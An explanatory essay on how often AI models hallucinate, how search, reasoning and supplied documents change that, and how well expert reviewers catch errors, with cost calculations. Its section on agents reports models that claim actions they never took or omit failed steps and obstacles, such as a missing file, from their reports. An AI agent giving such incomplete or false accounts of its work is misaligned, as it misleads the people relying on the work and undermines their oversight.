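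Supporters of the inevitability view can still point to the gap between the two leaders. A model with Fable 5.2's accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate would have a net score of 78, 11 points above the best on the leaderboard. Developers can achieve very low error rates through abstention, or high accuracy, but no model yet has both. The figures don't show whether that is a limit or only the next thing to improve.

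### Looking things up

Artificial Analysis tests models without search, arguing that a model needs some knowledge even to search well. A programmer's question about "MCP" usually concerns the Model Context Protocol, and a model that doesn't know this may search for the wrong thing. But most people who want a fact can turn search on, and someone who holds users responsible for hallucinations would say they should.

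Web search works very well for short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking with search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026, *HalluHard*), while Kalai and colleagues measured 49% for GPT-5 without it. About 3% of the test's own questions or reference answers are estimated to be faulty.

Fan and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, wanted a test that models could not solve just by searching. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

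A judging program then breaks the answers into single claims, finds the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge looks at the whole response and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

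The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search.

| Model | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search cut the average by about 16 points for one model and 30 for the other. It did not help in two of the eight comparisons. Better models have replaced these ones from late 2025, so the levels are probably out of date.

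Search removes a larger share of invented references than of unsupported claims, and that pattern is more likely to last than the averages. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims whose reference failed the check from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a search result, so a model could find the right paper and then make up what was in it. Opus 4.5 did better, falling from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because it cited more encyclopedias and fewer papers. If so, some of its advantage comes from choosing sources it could read, which may not be the sources a researcher wants.

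This test also counts a true statement as an error if it has the wrong source attached, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, its decisions about what a source supports matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, the error rate remains well above zero for someone who picked a leading model, turned on search and asked for citations, which counts against the strong version of the misuse argument.

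Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with 350 short questions, to see when models abstain. Some questions were about paintings and papers that did not exist, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to make things up about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it reliable. A test built on invented names may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with questions about real things.

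### Thinking longer, talking longer

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can set how much they do this. Turning this reasoning on usually lowers the hallucination rate. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of its claims with reasoning off and 28.8% with reasoning at its lowest setting. Further increases had no consistent effect, with rates of 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

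One reason is that a model that reasons more also writes more, and each extra detail can be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources in its legal answers with reasoning off and 920 at high effort. On AA-Omniscience, where answers are short, extra effort does little harm but also little good at the top of the range. Between the high and maximum settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, and its implied share of wrong answers falls from 13% to 12%. Gains this small are to be expected if reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

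Larger GPT-5 models hallucinated less on HalluHard. Without search or reasoning, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The rate for the newer GPT-5.2 was 58.8%.

Models hallucinate more in long conversations when answers need citations. Their earlier replies become part of the prompt, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, hallucination became less frequent as conversations went on, because they tended to begin with "build this" and narrow to "fix this function", which leaves less to invent. Users can reduce the risk by starting a new conversation or asking narrower questions. This is one of the few findings that fit the misuse account well, though very few users could be expected to know about it.

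### What an instruction can do

Some evidence supports telling a model to say when it isn't sure. In Kalai and colleagues' experiments on SimpleQA, the wording of the prompt changed how often some models guessed, but the models remained overconfident even when told that mistakes would be penalized. Instructions can only bring out caution that a model has already learned in training.

Asking a model for sources doesn't prevent hallucination and can lead to more fabricated citations. Every model on HalluHard was asked for sources, and all still made claims that failed verification. In Naboulsi's experiment on open models without search, post-trained models fabricated more citations when asked to provide them. Asking for sources is useful mainly when the model can look them up and the user intends to open them.

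Instructions to flag doubt may also have benefits that these tests don't measure. AA-Omniscience has no separate grade for "I think it was 1987, but check", although a reader would treat that very differently from an unqualified "1987". A model that learned to hedge accurately would be safer to use, but its score might not change.

The choice of model can affect the hallucination rate more than the wording of the prompt. Someone who needs few wrong answers and can tolerate unanswered questions is better served by Gemini 4 Carbon than by Fable 5.2. The "right tool" argument is sensible here, but the user is choosing among behaviours that developers built.

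### When the answer is in front of the model

A person can also supply the document, so the model doesn't have to remember or find anything. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has tested this since 2023. It asks each model to summarize a document using only that text, then uses a detection program to look for statements the document doesn't support. On the original set of short articles, the best models had hallucination rates below 2%. In November 2025, Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, including legal, medical and financial ones. Several reasoning models, including GPT-5, had rates above 10% on these.

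So when a careful user supplies a document, the hallucination rate falls close to zero on easy material but stays higher on hard material. Missing knowledge can't easily explain the remaining errors because the facts are in the prompt, so the singleton argument about rare facts does not apply to them.

The best-known test of retrieval in professional work is the Stanford-led study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In 2024 they put just over 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without search. The study showed that searching a trusted database did not make a chatbot's answers reliable. However, it tested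 products from two years ago, so its figures shouldn't be quoted as the current error rate of legal AI.

HalluHard reuses many of the questions from Magesh and colleagues' study and adds 50 modelled on California bar exams. With search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated on 33.0% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2-thinking on 35.6%. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 33% to judge whether models have improved, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, while HalluHard counts single claims, made over three turns by general models that search the open web.

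A newer legal benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis with the legal AI company Harvey, is stricter about hallucinations. It consists of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, and a judging panel compares each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is much closer to how a court would treat the work, and it gives developers a direct reason to get rid of such errors.

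### Agents that leave out what went wrong

When a model works as an agent for an hour and then reports back, its report can mislead. The agent may claim actions it never took, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the missing button, or it may leave out a step that failed, which creates a false impression even if every sentence in the report is true.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

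Under a strict definition, an omission is not a hallucination, because the agent has stated nothing false, but it has the same effect on the person who receives the work. An analyst who gets a finished spreadsheet will assume it includes all the files, and nothing in it shows that one failed to load. This can happen even when the user asked a clear question and chose the right tool.

Grading is a plausible explanation here too. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives agents 657 tasks in simulated business software and scores them by checking the final state of the databases. The score ignores what the agent tells the user, so an agent that fails gets the same mark whether or not it admits the failure. AA-Briefcase, another test in the index, does let agents declare a task impossible and say why, which is the equivalent of answering "I don't know". We can only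 guess whether a different scoring rule would have prevented the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra. But added instructions reduce them, which suggests that the model can report the obstacles and often doesn't. That looks more like a behavior learned in training than a limit of the method.

### Hard tests and ordinary questions

All the high rates above come from questions chosen because models find them hard. Artificial Analysis removes questions once most models can answer them, and HalluHard deliberately uses questions about niche information. Models hallucinate far less often on ordinary requests, which are easier.

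GPT-5-thinking is a good example of this because it has been run on both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts its results on three older tests. Its rate was 1.1% and 1.4% on two sets of questions that call for long answers about well-documented subjects, and 3.7% on a set of biographies. With search on, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On HalluHard, without search, the same model averaged 64.8%. Some of that gap comes from HalluHard's stricter rule, which also counts true claims with bad citations, but most of it probably comes from the subject matter.

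The misuse account therefore fits well-documented subjects quite well. A person who asks a good model about photosynthesis with search on will see about one false claim in a hundred. That rate is negligible for casual reading, but a long report can easily contain several hundred claims, and so several false ones.

Ordinary use mixes familiar and obscure subjects, so a model can have a low overall error rate and still be unreliable on the points the user is least likely to know already. Suppose that 95% of the claims in someone's work concern familiar subjects, where 1% are wrong, and 5% concern obscure ones, where 60% are wrong. About 4% of all the claims would then be wrong, and three quarters of those errors would be in the obscure 5%.

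## Whether expert reviewers catch the errors

A model that gets 4% of its claims wrong does little harm if a qualified reviewer finds the false ones before anyone acts on them, and there are good reasons to expect the reviewer to succeed.

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Few people could quickly factor 8,633, but anyone can confirm that it equals 89 × 97. A lawyer may spend a day looking for a precedent but need only ten minutes to read one that a colleague suggests. Kalai and colleagues base their theorem about pretraining on the same idea, that judging a statement is easier than writing one.

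Professions also have long experience with expert review. Law firm partners read associates' drafts and senior doctors check junior doctors' decisions, without expecting the juniors to be infallible. A reviewer who signs the work has a reputation, and perhaps a licence, to protect. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, points out that such review is the only form of oversight that deals with a false claim before it does damage, because audits happen afterwards and policies don't involve checking individual outputs. The firm still doubts that review works well in practice.

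The case for expert review is strongest when the reviewer can find the error from the output alone with a little effort, as with the multiplication. It is weaker for a stranger's birthday, because nothing in the sentence shows that the date is wrong. The reviewer has to decide that the date is worth checking and then look it up.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a document makes n claims and a share e of them is false. The reviewer has a catch rate c, which is the share of the false claims that the reviewer finds. The average number of errors left is

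n × e × (1 − c)

and, if errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is left is

1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))^n.

If a document makes 100 claims, 4% of them are false, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, an average of 0.4 errors remain, and about one document in three still contains at least one error. The table gives the results for other catch rates.

| Catch rate | Errors left per document | Documents with at least one error |
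|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 4.0 | 98% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |

The reviewer would have to catch 99.75% of the errors to reduce the share of faulty documents to 1%. If errors cluster in a few documents, fewer documents are affected, but the average number of errors per document stays the same. Using a better model that halves the share of false claims to 2% has the same effect as halving the share of errors the reviewer misses. Either change reduces the share of documents with an error from 33% to 18%.

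Catching 90% of errors is excellent for a briefing where one wrong detail hardly matters, but poor for a court filing, where a single invented case can lead to a fine.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, gives several reasons why checking AI output is hard. She compares the reviewer to someone supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the consequences. This is harder than a partner's review of an associate's draft, because an associate can say which parts need a second look.

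One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

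Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with bad advice. These figures are not estimates for a real clinic, because the experimenters made up the suggestions, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that traditional review has the same weakness, and that we know little about how well it worked before AI. Marks & Clerk asks how often lawyers used to cite cases they had not fully read, and notes that professions have seldom measured such things.

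Reviewers can also miss what the software leaves out. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many errors. But a reviewer could easily make the same mistake with an agent's report that doesn't mention a file the agent failed to open.

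Fluent writing also makes errors harder to catch. Feigh cites research showing that people judge material that is easy to read as more likely to be true. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so the reviewer doesn't get the warning that a muddled paragraph from a junior would give. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they wrote themselves far better than what they only read, so a reviewer starts with a weaker grasp of the document than an author would have. Marks & Clerk also identifies confirmation bias as a problem. A lawyer who has asked for cases that support an argument, and received some, has little desire to find fault with them.

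Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and co-authors had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner on each image. Trained radiologists and airport security staff also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

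If reading works the same way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Better models can still leave fewer errors undetected. In 1,000 images, a 7% miss rate on 500 targets leaves 35 unfound, while a 30% miss rate on 10 targets leaves 3. Targets became 50 times rarer but misses only about 12 times rarer, so the improvement is smaller than the drop in targets suggests. Searching a picture is different from judging a paragraph, so the size of the effect in text is uncertain.

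Reviewers also can't be sure when to stop checking, because they don't know whether any errors remain, whereas someone writing a memo can usually tell when it is finished. If 4% of the claims were false, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would still find no errors 44% of the time.

Finally, people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. Feigh describes them as weighing what they gain and lose by checking, and cites a research team that found adding simple explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to a system more often when its output is harder to verify. Claims that are hard to verify most need checking, because a careless reader can't judge them by eye. Feigh also cites evidence that people are less likely to fix a mistake they have found when fixing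 it takes more work.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the controlled experiments on these questions come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other half.

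About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had unaltered advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was right about 62% of the time in the three cases with planted errors.

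The doctors often reached the right answer despite the wrong advice, though some may never have looked at it. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how well these doctors would have done on their own. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them. Sánchez adds that it doesn't show training to be useless, because every participant had taken the course.

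Answering patients' messages is closer to ordinary review, because the doctor receives a finished draft and only has to approve or correct it. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each of these four, as PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* also reports, and no more than 15 missed any one of them, a catch rate of 25% to 35%.

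Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed the error in well over half, so some must have edited a draft without correcting its error. An edit is evidence that a doctor read the draft, but not that they checked it. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study included only four errors and 20 people, so the catch rate could easily differ elsewhere, but it would have to be about three times as high to reach 90%.

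Experiments that plant errors in a model's advice exaggerate the danger of following it, because they need many errors to measure the effect. People who follow the advice can benefit on balance when most of it is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the baseline.

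*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the model's content. That is reassuring, but the result doesn't show what the doctors did when the model was wrong.

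The best result comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The reading workload fell by 44%, and the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was no worse.

AI support works there but has done less for open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests that the difference is how easily experts can check the output. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. When a chatbot proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the argument that review works when checking is easier than producing. Much professional writing contains both claims that are easy to check and claims that are not. A reviewer can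 easily compare a date in a contract summary with the contract, but has to read the whole contract to check a conclusion that it contains no unusual risks.

### Fabricated references in peer review

By that reasoning, scientific peer review should catch almost every invented reference, because several specialists read each paper and searching for a title takes about a minute.

Expert reviewers don't catch all the errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Samar Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, and many of them presumably knew a good deal about language models.

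Two thirds of the citations were entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors listed with a title they never wrote. Some included a working link to an unrelated paper, which would satisfy a reviewer who only checked that the link opened. Ansari argues that such combinations explain why reviewers missed the citations.

That may be true of some, but others would not have fooled anyone who read them. One citation named its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. More likely, nobody read those entries. Peer reviewers mostly see their job as judging a paper's ideas and experiments, and Ansari notes that the process includes no effective check of citations. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether experts can recognise a fake reference, but much better evidence that expert review provides little assurance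 unless somebody has told the expert what to check.

The figures don't give a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations the reviewers did stop. What they show is that the number getting through has grown quickly:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one such reference. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).
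- In biomedicine, a survey in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports.
- At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, verified cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

More authors using AI would produce this growth even if reviewers were as careful as before. Another large audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covered 111 million references and estimated that about 147,000 were hallucinated in 2025. It found that existing safeguards catch some of these but miss many.

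Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the *Lancet* survey, began it after his own error. In a Chinese newspaper interview, 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), he describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He studies AI and checked all his references because he knew that it invents things, but through several rounds of revision he missed a fake one that the chatbot had inserted. The journal's editor then queried it.

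Topaz's expert review missed the error in the manuscript, but the editor's caught it. Topaz had read the text many times and believed he had dealt with the problem, while the editor was reading it for the first time. Without such an editor, errors tend to stay in the paper. At the time of the survey, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

### When the reviewer is wrong

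So far the model has been wrong and the expert has had the chance to notice. As models improve, the reverse happens more often.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right. The organisers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

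A reviewer who trusted the experts' answers would have replaced correct results with wrong ones. The mistakes were found only because the organisers checked both sides when there was a disagreement.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ali Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, most of them at Yale, re-examined answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises, they attributed only 4 of 152 cases to model error, and the rest to flawed questions, flawed reference solutions or faulty grading. Grading software caused much of this. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. But people had made many mistakes too. The physicists had to repair 29 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists wrote.

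The audit of those three benchmarks covered only questions that one model had failed on every attempt. It could therefore find good answers that a grader had rejected, but not bad answers that a grader had accepted, so it provides little evidence of how often experts approve a model's mistakes.

A reviewer who isn't relying on a wrong answer key can still reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors, half of whom had access to GPT-4, worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors had stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, or had written poor prompts, but they did not test these explanations.

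Expert reviewers are still useful. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 made four errors on the physics problems. In one, it took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt. A specialist who checked only the calculation might have found nothing wrong, but anyone who compared it with the prompt could have caught the mistake. In such cases, the reviewer's advantage comes from knowing the task and doesn't depend on being better at physics than the model.

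### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers need to know their field well enough to spot a mistake, and they mostly learned it by doing the work themselves. If AI does more of the work, they may get worse at checking it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% after.

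A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the design can't show that the software caused it. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that the season or some other trend may have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also calls for a cautious reading.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

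| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After they lost access to it, their results were not significantly different from their initial results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

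The Norwegian study is the stronger one, since it was designed to answer the question and followed the same doctors through all three phases. However, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and an earlier trial that Sánchez describes found that the smallest growths are among those the software is best at finding. If doctors had become less watchful only for those growths, the Norwegian study would have missed the change, though the Polish study could have detected it.

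Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill look unlikely over a period of months. They are weak evidence about lawyers or analysts who spend years approving drafts, and even weaker evidence about beginners who never learn to write one unaided.

### What raises the catch rate

One promising method is to show reviewers where to look for errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors with AI training, who were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were the average of assessments by three models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage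 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A warning light makes checking seem more worthwhile and gives the reviewer a place to start. It could backfire if all three models shared the original model's mistake, because a green light on a wrong answer would give the reviewer another reason to accept it. On balance, the doctors in this trial were better off with the light.

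Another method is to plant known errors. Airport security systems in many countries project images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags and tell the operator afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls, where only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a further experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same type. If a firm planted fake case names in its drafts, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting fake case names but still miss real cases that don't support the argument.

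Simply making people more thorough has worked less well. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed searchers where they had not yet looked.

The traditional remedy is a second reviewer. If two people each catch 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both, and the share of faulty documents in the earlier example falls from 33% to 4%. But reviewers often miss the same errors. If one error in ten is a plausible date that nobody would think to look up, adding reviewers cannot raise the catch rate above 90%. Experiments on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets did no better than having two people screen each image, so neither method is clearly better.

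Expertise may help most in choosing what to look up. In the earlier example of work that mixes familiar and obscure subjects, three quarters of the errors were in the obscure 5% of the claims. A reviewer who properly checked only those claims would remove most of the errors with a twentieth of the effort. Nothing in the text marks these claims, so the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognize them.

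## What expert review costs and when it pays

Even a reviewer who catches nearly every error may not be worth having if checking takes longer than doing the task. A short calculation shows when review stops being worthwhile.

Suppose a person working alone needs H minutes for a task. With a language model, the same person spends G minutes on the prompt and V minutes checking the draft. A share p of the drafts are faulty, and each faulty draft takes R minutes to repair. The average time per task is then

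G + V + p × R.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes alone (H = 60). Prompting the model takes 5 minutes (G = 5), and 30% of its outputs need repairs (p = 0.3) that take 40 minutes (R = 40). Prompting and repairs then take an average of 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 37 minutes, and using the model saves 23. If checking takes 45 minutes, the total is 62 minutes, which is 2 minutes slower than working alone. The break-even checking time is 43 minutes (V = 43).

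Errors that slip through add a further loss. If the reviewer has a catch rate of c, and a missed error costs L minutes on top of the repair it needs anyway, the model pays when

G + V + p × R + p × (1 − c) × L < H.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses similar inputs but assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task. Under that assumption, with R = 60, the break-even checking time falls from 43 minutes to 37. In that analysis, a worker's value before AI depended only on how efficiently they did the task, but with AI it also depends on how reliably they check.

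The loss from missed errors is easy to overlook because it comes later and often falls on someone else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares two analysts who receive the same AI-written page of figures from three companies' filings, a page that would take 90 minutes to compile by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. Skipping the check saved 28 minutes, but that is a gain only if whoever finds the two wrong figures loses less than 28 minutes to them.

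### Expensive checkers and expensive mistakes

When the checker earns more than the person who would have done the task, savings should be measured in money, not minutes. Suppose a junior employee on $30 an hour would take an hour to do the task alone. With the model, the junior spends 17 minutes on prompting and repairs, which costs $8.50, and a senior colleague on $90 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the draft, which costs $30. The work takes 23 fewer minutes but costs $38.50 instead of $30. Checking would break even at 43 minutes if the checker also earned $30 an hour, but at $90 an hour it breaks even at about 14.

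This assumes that nobody would have checked the junior's own work. If the senior would have spent 15 minutes checking it anyway, the old method costs $52.50 and the model saves $14. A firm that already reviews everything therefore gains more from the model than one that must add a reviewer.

Serious mistakes justify more checking, up to a point. Suppose that 20 minutes of checking catches 90% of the faulty drafts, and that each further 20 minutes catches 90% of those that remain. The table shows the average total minutes per task, including the expected loss from missed errors.

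| Checking time | Tasks with a missed error | Total if a missed error costs 10 hours | Total if it costs 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 197 | 917 |
| 20 minutes | 3% | 55 | 127 |
| 40 minutes | 0.3% | 59 | 66 |
| 60 minutes | 0.03% | 77 | 78 |

If a missed error wastes 10 hours, 20 minutes of checking is the best of these choices, and the total time with the model is slightly less than the 60 minutes the task takes without it. If a missed error wastes 50 hours, 40 minutes of checking is best, but the total is 66 minutes, so the person should do the task without the model.

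That conclusion assumes that people working alone make no mistakes. If 2% of their tasks contain an uncaught error, and each error loses 50 hours, errors add an average of 60 minutes per task. Working alone then takes an average of 120 minutes per task, including time lost to errors, which is almost twice as long as using the model with careful checking. So the case against using a model for high-stakes work depends on how often the people it would replace make mistakes, which few organisations have measured.

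Lijo allows for this by counting only the extra errors, meaning the share of finished work that is faulty with the tool minus the share that is faulty without it. Dividing the time saved per task by this difference gives the break-even loss per error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile if an error loses less than 600 minutes. This figure is useful because readers can compare it with what an error would lose them in their own work.

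On some tasks, AI models already make fewer errors than people. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to test AI models, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. According to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), they scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. With so few errors to fix, nearly all the cost of expert review would come from checking. Still, 20 perfect attempts don't prove that checking is unnecessary. They covered only four tasks, and a model that failed 13% of the time would get 20 in a row right about once in 16 tries.

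### What makes checking slow

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims can be caught by checking them against arithmetic, a cited source or a written specification, but detecting others takes as much expertise as giving the right answer.

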